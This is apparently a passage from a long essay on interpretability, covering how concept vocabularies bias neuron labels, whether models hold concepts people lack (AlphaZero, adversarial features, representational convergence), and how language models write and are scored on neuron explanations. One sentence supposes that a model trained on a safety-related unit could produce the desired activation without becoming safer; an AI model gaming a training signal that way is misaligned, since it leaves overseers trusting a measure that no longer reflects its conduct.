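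The new headings also divide the subject differently. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) gives examples from its own catalog in *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*. A report on deterring illegal employment used to have one heading combining illegal aliens, employment and government policy, but now has one for policy on foreign workers and another for illegal immigration. A report about lawful guest workers with a chapter on illegal immigration could have the same two headings, so readers can no longer distinguish the two reports' subjects by headings alone.

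Governments can also change a heading's name without changing what it covers. American Libraries' *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that the Library revised 45 headings in February 2025 to comply with an executive order. The heading for the Gulf of Mexico became "America, Gulf of", and the one for Denali became "McKinley, Mount (Alaska)".

The best-known case in machine learning is the set of categories for people in the full ImageNet dataset, which has many more classes than the 1,000 used in its competition. Its builders took nouns from WordNet, searched the web for pictures of each one, and paid crowd workers to confirm the matches. Because they chose the nouns first, some categories were given pictures even though no picture could show what the noun meant. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen describe a photo of a child in sunglasses that was labeled "failure,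 loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang and colleagues audited all 2,832 of ImageNet's categories for people. They judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive, and found only 158 of the other 1,239 easy to recognize in a picture. By these criteria, about 6% of the categories would be suitable labels for units in an image network.

Deleting the other 94% would remove words that researchers need to find out whether a network trained on such pictures has learned to connect certain faces with "failure" or "criminal". A labeling tool could instead search with an offensive term and display a neutral description. The Library of Congress does something similar in its record for "Noncitizens", which keeps "Illegal aliens" and "Undocumented immigrants" as cross-references so that readers who search for either phrase still find the heading.

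### Shared origins

Many of the lists in interpretability research go back to WordNet or to image captions.

| List | Origin of its terms |
|---|---|
| ImageNet class names | WordNet nouns |
| Object names in ADE20K, one of the datasets in Broden | annotators' words, matched to WordNet |
| ConceptNet | volunteers' contributions, Wiktionary, WordNet and other sources |
| SpLiCE and the list of Canizales and colleagues | image captions |
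| TextSpan | image descriptions written by ChatGPT |
| Default list of CLIP-Dissect | the most common English words |

Some labels are visibly taken from WordNet. The best match for the shop-window unit that La Rosa and Gilpin studied was "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", a full set of WordNet synonyms. The competition's 1,000 class names also come from WordNet, but only three of them are kinds of people, so they avoid most of WordNet's insults but can describe very little about people.

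Labels from ImageNet, ADE20K and ConceptNet may therefore agree simply because all three draw on WordNet.

### The sentiment neuron

A single well-chosen word can also mislead. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units, which became known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a review was positive or negative. On film reviews, a classifier that used only this unit was 92.3% accurate, compared with 92.9% for one that used all of them. When the researchers fixed the unit's value, the network wrote praise or complaints depending on the value.

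"Sentiment" is a reasonable first label, but these tests support a narrower one, such as "favorable or unfavorable review". The word "sentiment" also suggests grief, nostalgia and mixed feelings, which tests on positive and negative reviews don't cover. Suppose such a unit agrees with human judgments of sentiment on 95% of reviews but only 55% of other texts, barely better than guessing. It would still agree on 93% of a test set made up of 950 reviews and 50 other texts.

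The name "sentiment neuron" can also give the impression that the network keeps its information about sentiment in one place. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier detected sentiment almost as well without that neuron, and that a classifier using 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one using the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron summarized information that the network also held elsewhere.

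Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) connect such names with confirmation bias in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Researchers hope to find human-like concepts in networks, and this hope affects how they judge whether a concept matches their own. Someone who has named a unit "sentiment" will naturally test it on more reviews, where it does well, and has less reason to try obituaries or sarcasm. Hewitt and colleagues would call the unit "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that its meaning is still unsettled.

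They also ask why safety teams would not be using a high-level concept of safety in training if researchers had already found one inside models. This is a fair challenge to confident labels, but a weak test of them, because a unit could match the human concept well and still be a poor training tool. For instance, the model could learn to produce the desired activation in the unit without becoming safer.

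### How far the argument goes

The case against taking labels from a list at face value has four premises:

1. Every list divides the world according to choices that somebody made for some purpose.
2. A method that uses the list can describe a model only in terms of those divisions.
3. The model may divide things differently.
4. Readers take the labels as facts about the model.

If all four hold, some of what readers believe about a model is really about the list.

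The history of subject headings and the dog breeds in ImageNet are good evidence for the first premise. The second follows from how the methods work, although combining terms makes the limit less strict. Hewitt and colleagues assume the third rather than prove it. The direction that responded to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state" is a possible example, but the SAE itself may have created that boundary. The fourth is a claim about readers. The sentiment neuron is an example of the mistake but doesn't show how common it is.

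The argument shows that the risk is real, but not how large it is. The clearest case is the bird network that received labels such as "pool table" from a list of everyday scenes. The bias is probably milder and harder to notice in general-purpose lists.

A defender of lists can accept all four premises and answer that every description needs some categories. Mai (2016), in *Marginalization and Exclusion*, places Olson's work beside an essay by Jorge Luis Borges about John Wilkins, who tried to design a language that would organize all human thought in the seventeenth century. Borges concluded that every classification of the universe is arbitrary and conjectural. On this view, changing the list only replaces one bias with another, and researchers should disclose their categories and vary them.

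This is a good answer to anyone who demands a neutral list, but it doesn't make all lists equally good, because labels imply predictions that can turn out to be wrong. "Dog" and "harness" both come from human categories, but "harness" is the better label for the harness unit because it predicts the unit's activations much more accurately.

A note about where the words came from also has limits, because someone who searches thousands of labels is unlikely to read it. Comparing several lists can reveal only the slants they don't share, so three lists of English nouns will not expose a preference for nouns.

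### Reducing the slant

Using several vocabularies at once helps most when they differ in kind. La Rosa and Gilpin let users divide their terms into separate sets, such as objects, parts and colors. The segmentation model gives each pixel one term per set, so the same pixel can be "dog" in one set and "brown" in another. The method can then describe a unit using one set, or search all sets together and choose the level of detail that best fits the activations. It also recomputes only the sets that a user changes. The user still has to think of the sets, so the method won't include one for social relations, for example, unless the user asks for it.

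To measure the bias a concept list introduces, a researcher can label the same units with two different lists, keeping the images and scoring rule the same. The units worth examining by hand are those whose two labels make different predictions.

Stating the scope next to a label can prevent misreadings. Berman asked the Library to replace "Heresy" with a heading that named the religion, and the Library now uses "Heresies, Christian". Similarly, the label "sentiment (English product and film reviews)" shows where the evidence comes from. For a whole list, a useful statement would give the source of the terms, the languages, the date, and any categories the compilers removed.

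Researchers can also take terms from the model's own behavior. Concept Lens, for example, doesn't require anyone to choose the subjects beforehand. But its phrases come from a model trained on human text and may repeat that text's slant. Methods that decode activations into sentences can likewise pick up a slant from the summaries used to train them. Descriptions of what happens when researchers change a unit depend less on a list of subjects. "Raises the probability of a closing bracket" is still a human description, but anyone can test it by increasing the unit's activation and checking whether a closing bracket becomes more likely as the next token.

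## Concepts that people have no word for

A longer or better-balanced list of concepts helps only if people already have a term for what a unit tracks. A model may also use alien concepts, which are concepts that people have no word for, whether or not they could learn them. If alien concepts are common, even a list of every word in every language would miss many of the concepts a model uses.

### Two overlapping sets

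In a 2022 talk, the interpretability researcher Been Kim drew human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as two overlapping circles. The overlap contains concepts that both have, H − M contains concepts only people have, and M − H contains concepts only the machine has. The talk's ICLR abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, describes the ultimate goal as a language that lets people learn from AI.

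The circles are a simplification, because people can have a concept without having a word for it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that Russian requires speakers to choose between a word for lighter blue and one for darker blue. English has the broader word "blue", but English speakers can still see the difference. The edges of the circles are also blurred. Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection would show most concepts in the overlap to differ between people and machines.

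A system can also be strange without having alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues give three examples: a system may be more capable than people, have bad goals that we could describe in ordinary words, or propose ideas that nobody would have thought of but that scientists understand once they hear them.

### Five explanations for a missing name

If no label fits a unit well, there are at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different test.

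| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The concept has a word, but the list lacks it | Add the word and label the unit again |
| The concept takes a long description | Have someone who has only read the description predict when the unit is active on new inputs |
| People could learn the concept but haven't named it | Teach it with examples alone, then test the learners on new ones and compare them with people who studied unrelated examples |
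| People may be unable to learn the concept | Check whether good teaching keeps failing even though another network learns the concept from the same examples |
| The unit is an artifact of the method | Look for it in independently trained feature dictionaries, and check whether changing it affects the output more than changing a random direction does |

It makes sense to test for artifacts first, since there is little point in teaching people a direction that the model doesn't use. The harness unit is an example of a missing word. A unit that is active on reviews that complain about a product but praise its fast delivery would be an example of a long description. No single word covers such reviews, but anyone given that description could recognize one.

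Suppose a learner in the teaching test has to sort 20 new examples into those that activate the unit and those that don't. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is fairly good evidence of learning. A low score is much harder to interpret, because the lesson may have been bad, or the learner may understand the concept but be unable to recognize it in the examples. For instance, "this image has an odd number of dark pixels" is easy to understand, but nobody can tell by looking. Learners should therefore have time and tools, and even then, repeated failure shows only that nobody has learned the concept yet.

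Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can study a representation without knowing what it means, by giving it an identifier, measuring when it is active, and changing it to see what happens. They also expect, on mathematical grounds, that some properties will have no description, because a system's states can have more properties than there are finite descriptions.

The argument applies even to twenty on/off switches, which have about a million possible states. A property is true of some of these states and false of the others, so there are 2 to the power of about a million properties. Most of them take about a million bits to describe, roughly the length of a short book. But most would be useless to a trained network, because they are as irregular as a million coin flips. The argument shows that alien concepts are possible, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that whether models contain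 any is an empirical question.

### Move 37

The best-known candidate for an alien concept comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that Kim used the match as an example in the talk.

People can describe AlphaGo's move in ordinary Go terms, as a shoulder hit on the fifth line, but they don't know why AlphaGo played it. AlphaGo might have recognized a pattern that players have never named, or combined several familiar ideas in an unusual way. It might also have used no general concept, since it chose moves partly by searching through many possible continuations.

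A single move can't show which of these is right. Move 37 is evidence of superhuman play, but only weak evidence that AlphaGo has a concept people lack. To find out, researchers would have to find something inside AlphaGo that was active before this move and also in other positions, then check whether players could learn to recognize those positions. Hewitt and colleagues write that the general concept behind the move has yet to be understood, which assumes that there is one.

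### Image features that look like noise

Image networks provide a better-tested candidate. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such changes often alter real patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice.

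"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether a network can learn useful patterns that people don't notice. The researchers slightly altered training images so that a network misclassified them, then labeled each image with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, the images looked badly mislabeled, with pictures of cats labeled "deer". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

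In a stricter version, the wrong label was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled a deer. A network that relied on the visible content would classify every cat in the test set as a deer. The new network still got 44% right, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for ordinary pictures.

Later work narrowed the claim. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that a new network learned nothing useful from, so some are quirks of one network. Li and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that the patterns are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example to fill in missing parts of images. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that people are slightly sensitive to the patterns too. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and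 asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat.

These features pass part of the test for artifacts, because they predict the class of new images and a second network can learn them, and they have no everyday name. But nobody has shown that people couldn't learn them with training or image-processing tools. It is unclear whether they are a few concepts or thousands of faint correlations. If they are thousands of correlations, a new word for them would be about as informative as "texture".

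### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most complete attempt to find concepts that people have no word for and teach them to people used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which followed a 2023 preprint.

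AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations along both. They then looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfied

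v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t steps of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ the activation after t steps of the rejected one. Such a vector points toward something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so a usable version has to demand some minimum difference. To reduce noise, the researchers added rejected continuations that branched off at later moves.

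The researchers had reason to expect new concepts in two of the network's late layers. In one layer, the activations for positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The other layer showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

The next step tested whether another AI could learn the candidate vectors, and it removed 97.6% of them. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. After training on some of these positions, it had to find the right moves in others.

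A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. It checked whether each vector was easier to rebuild from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from directions found in human games. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The filter measures what people have played, as represented inside AlphaZero, rather than what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in games because good opponents prevent it, so the filter could pass some concepts that strong players already understand.

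Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-phase study. First, each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

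| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain is consistent only with 7 of 16. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

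The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across 13 concepts can't be much below 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though four puzzles per concept is very few.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles had counterintuitive answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They also mention overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped distinguish learning a concept from learning AlphaZero's style.

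The experiments with the AI student did include such a comparison. Students trained on one concept's positions improved more on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more than the other students on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably not specific to the concept, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

One of the concepts shows how hard it is to tell whether an idea is new. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, then gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight to gain a long-term advantage. Chess players have words for each part of this plan. In another puzzle for the same concept, the plan includes a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4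 afterward, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common or what makes this a distinct concept. The concept could be an unnamed one that people can learn, or a combination of known ideas that takes a paragraph to describe. Hewitt and colleagues cite the study as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". The results fit that reading but don't establish it, and Schut and colleagues call the human experiment a proof of concept.

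### The case for shared concepts

Many researchers expect capable systems to end up with much the same concepts as people, and as each other. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth gives a reason, using a container of gas as an example. The positions of individual molecules make almost no difference to anything far away, so someone across the room can predict nearly everything that matters from the gas's temperature, pressure and volume. Any system that learns to make such predictions efficiently will therefore need something like the concept of temperature. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most things have compact summaries of this kind, that human concepts correspond to them, and that a wide variety of minds would learn them.

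*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the related claim that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

They also prove a version for an idealized world. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur near each other in time. In the ideal case, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations a and b is

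log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + a constant

This is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would then learn the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more similar to image models. The researchers reproduced a finding that distances between colors in language models resemble the distances people perceive.

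*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between the network's representations and human chess concepts. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so this is better evidence that networks converge on human concepts than finding those concepts in language models, which learn from human writing. Apparently some human concepts are useful enough for chess that a program will discover them by itself.

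### How detailed is the agreement?

The main measure in this debate is how often an image model and a language model pick the same neighbors in a set of 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, the image model's neighbors are the ten pictures it treats as most similar, and the language model's neighbors are the ten pictures whose captions it treats as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common. The highest score between language and image models in the 2024 study was about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbors matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences.

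With so few pictures to choose from, two models can agree simply because no closer match is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding more pictures. The agreement score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Given a photo of a car, the image model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car.

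When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the closest 1% of the collection as neighbors, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the fall in agreement at least partly to the measure, since ten neighbors cover a much shorter distance in a crowded collection. The two explanations are compatible, because the claim of a fully shared representation requires agreement over short distances.

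Agreement improved as captions grew to between 100 and 250 words, then leveled off without closing the gap. A language model may organize the same information differently, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that words can't express what the image model represents.

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measures used. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider networks can look more similar even when they are unrelated. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match also inflates the score, especially for deeper networks. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend toward similar overall structure largely disappeared, but items that were neighbors in one model still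 tended to be neighbors in another. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighborhoods were so large that they also reflected broad categories.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to each other than trained ones were (0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure). Similarity can therefore come from a shared architecture rather than from what the models have learned about the world.

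This evidence suggests that broad labels such as "dog" will often carry over from one capable model to another, while fine distinctions may not. But as Pierucci and colleagues note, two models could also converge on a concept that people can't express.

### Comparing models with people

Direct comparisons of people and networks often use the task of picking the odd one out of three objects. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects and 20 million simulated choices by an image network. They looked for a small number of properties that would predict the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

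Most of the human properties were about meaning, such as being food-related. More of the network's properties were visual, such as being round or green, or combined meaning and appearance. Raters found only about six of the network's properties too unclear to classify, compared with five of the human ones. People can describe most of the properties the network used, though it weighted them differently than humans did. We would not expect this if the network relied heavily on alien concepts. However, the method favors properties that are easy to interpret and affect many choices, so it could miss rare ones.

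Human and network properties can also differ even when they have similar names. When Mahner and colleagues compared the properties directly, the network's only approximated the human ones and were less consistent. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' suspicion about the concepts that humans and machines appear to share.

Du and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to language models, including one that accepts images, and obtained 66 properties that were largely interpretable and similar to people's. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with people using ratings from classic psychology experiments. The models grouped items into much the same broad categories as people, but were worse at capturing which members are typical, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. This suggests that language models and people agree on broad categories but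 differ within them, a pattern also suggested by the comparisons between image and language models.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) reported in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that an image model's size had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgments, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. The models may have lacked these human concepts.

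The clearest sign of a drift away from human concepts comes from chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studies a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift toward alien representations. A more ordinary explanation is that a network that has nearly chosen its move may no longer need to keep track of who controls the center.

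### Will stronger systems be harder to understand?

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and models to widen as systems become superhuman, because we don't yet know how to do what those systems can do. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow as models approached human performance. They also expect adversarial examples to persist, as well as cases where one meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes the response.

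Superhuman ability doesn't prove that a system uses concepts people lack, since a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic without using any. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman performance: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Only the last clearly requires new concepts. But the convergence argument doesn't rule out such concepts. If reality has useful patterns that people have missed, a better model of reality will include them, and several strong models might all learn the same ones.

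Evidence from chess also can't show whether AI systems in general learn concepts that people have no word for. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a specialized system might use effective shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They add that researchers often try to build AI that resembles people, which could lead systems to converge on human-like concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

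The two views lead to different predictions about what happens as systems improve. Researchers could compare them by measuring how well a chess program's activations match human concepts in versions ranging from beginner to superhuman level. If good concepts are universal, the match should keep improving or level off. If superhuman skill requires new concepts, the match should improve until the program reaches the level of the best human players and then decline. The test should cover all layers, so that a concept that has moved to a different layer isn't counted as lost.

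Another test would repeat the grandmaster study with increasingly strong systems and a proper control group. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that people should still learn most of the new concepts from examples. Hewitt and colleagues presumably expect such learning to become harder, which is one reason they propose inventing words for machine concepts.

Researchers could track how much general-purpose models agree on fine details by using the same large collection of pictures each time. When Koepke and colleagues used a million pictures, better language models largely stopped showing more agreement with an image model about the ten nearest neighbors. They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, but only on the original 1,024 pictures, where the score mostly reflects broad categories. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer ones fell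 short of the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, but they partly continued it when ranked by tests of language prediction and common sense. Koepke and colleagues kept the image models fixed, so improving both kinds of model together might give a different result.

Looking for the same alien concept in independently trained systems would also help. If AlphaZero's concepts also turned up in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, they would be less likely to be artifacts of one network. If grandmasters still couldn't learn some of the shared concepts, both views would be partly right, because the programs would have converged with each other but not with humans.

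## Labels written freely by a language model

Some concepts that have no word of their own can still be described in a phrase. A list of concepts is unlikely to include "patches of grass near animals", but a person or a language model could write that label after examining the images that activate a unit. Labels written this way aren't limited to a list, but they depend on which examples the writer gets and which phrases the writer tends to use.

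### Searching for an informative description

Hernandez and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, an early method of this kind for image networks, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. For each of about 20,000 units, they showed three crowd workers the image regions that most strongly activated the unit and asked what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the 60,000 descriptions.

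To label a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, E, and searches for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(d, E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would write d after seeing these regions, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d for any unit. The difference is large when a description fits this unit much better than it fits units in general. CLIP-Dissect uses a score of the same form but applies it only to terms on a list.

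Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit that was active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. The probabilities below are invented to show how the formula works on such a unit.

| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | log p(d \| E) | PMI | PMI with the second term weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| grass near animals | 0.02 | 0.0001 | −3.9 | 5.3 | −2.1 |

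An ordinary captioning model would choose "animals", the more probable phrase. PMI scores "grass near animals" higher because people would rarely write that about other units. But the full formula also penalizes common words such as "the", which makes the descriptions clumsy, so the researchers multiplied the second term by 0.2. With that weight, "animals" scores higher again in this example, which shows that making descriptions more fluent can also make them less precise.

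Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks excluded from its training, measuring how closely its descriptions matched human ones in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.27 to 0.34 for captioning without the second term. It described one unit as "splashes of water", for which Network Dissection's list had no clear equivalent. It also described brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes produced vague phrases like "similar color patterns". Because the score measures resemblance to human descriptions, MILAN would get no credit for describing something that all three people had missed.

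*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method that labels units without training a new model. An existing model captions the images that activate a unit most, and a language model summarizes the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the method picks a label based mainly on which pictures activate the unit most. In a crowdsourced comparison, people chose its label as the best more than twice as often as they chose the label from the strongest competing method.

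### One model explains, another predicts

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text. GPT-4 received excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, a step called simulation. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

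Bills and colleagues labeled all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer. When Bills and colleagues searched that layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718. Neurons were evidently poor units to label, but because the search selected directions for their high scores, those scores do not show that the model uses the directions.

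OpenAI suggests several reasons for the low scores. A neuron could have many meanings, or it could represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". Its effect on what the model does next could also matter. For example, a neuron that is active on periods might make the next word start with a capital letter, or help keep count of sentences. A low score is consistent with any of these explanations.

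### Why a broad label can score well

A high score can be misleading too. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, in *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), gives the example of a direction that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Two measures tell these mistakes apart:

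precision = share of the inputs fitting the label that activate the unit

recall = share of the inputs activating the unit that fit the label

The broad label has perfect recall but low precision, and the narrow one has the reverse. Simulation scores depend mostly on recall, because the test excerpts rarely include "stop" in other contexts.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, work through a similar case. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. Bills and colleagues scored labels on ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. If a share n of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

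1 − (1 − n)⁵

For n = 0.001, this is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the label can get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then wrote new test sentences for 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. The labels' average precision was 0.64 and their average recall was 0.50. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and on part of "Philadelphia", but not on "Thursday". The researchers also changed neurons' values and found no evidence that the output changed as the labels implied.

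The harness unit shows how much the choice of test examples matters. It is active on 40 of 1,000 images and inactive on the other 960, 84 of which show dogs. The table gives the share of images that each label would sort correctly.

| Label | Images that activate the unit | All inactive images | Inactive images of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 90% | 91% | 0% |
| harness | 90% | 99% | 90% |

The label "dog" looks almost as good as "harness" if the test draws its inactive images at random, but it fails completely if the test draws them from images of dogs.

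*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) creates such difficult tests automatically. Given a label such as "golden retriever", a language model lists related concepts, such as other breeds, and an image generator draws examples of each. The label scores well only if the unit responds more to golden retrievers than to the other breeds. If the comparison images showed cats and horses instead, the label "Pembroke corgi" might score just as well.

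Testing a label on newly generated examples also exposes labels that are too broad, since most new pictures of dogs would have no harness. EleutherAI had a language model write sentences to fit each label and found that, for a significant fraction of labels, none of the sentences activated the direction. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model wrote poor examples.

### Several labels for one unit

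The examples used to write a label matter as much as those used to test it. Many methods use only the strongest activations, which may show just one of the things a unit responds to. If the 20 strongest excerpts for a unit are all recipes, the language model writing the label has no evidence that legal clauses also activate it. EleutherAI found that labels based on the top examples were too narrow and did worse than labels based on a sample from the whole range of activations.

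*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) presents a method, PRISM, that gives each unit five labels. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. Earlier work had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

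To score a label, the researchers generated texts that fit it and measured how often one of these texts activated the unit more than a control text did. A useless label should score about 0.5. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, while the single label from Bills and colleagues averaged 0.64.

That comparison favors PRISM, because the best of five labels will usually score higher than a single label even if all of them are guesses. When Kopf and colleagues gave units labels that belonged to other units, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average over all five of PRISM's own labels was also 0.65, about the same as the single label's score. So PRISM often produces one very good label along with several mediocre ones.

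PRISM did less well on SAE directions. In the SAEs for Google's Gemma model, its best label averaged 0.54, compared with 0.58 for a method that also uses a unit's effect on the output, though the margins of error overlap. Since all of PRISM's excerpts come from the top 1%, it can still miss whatever a unit does at lower activations.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

Some units are hard to interpret until we look at their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI describes a direction that was active on punctuation and common words with no obvious connection. A language model could not explain the direction from excerpts where it was active, but the tokens it made more likely included "her", "she" and "herself".

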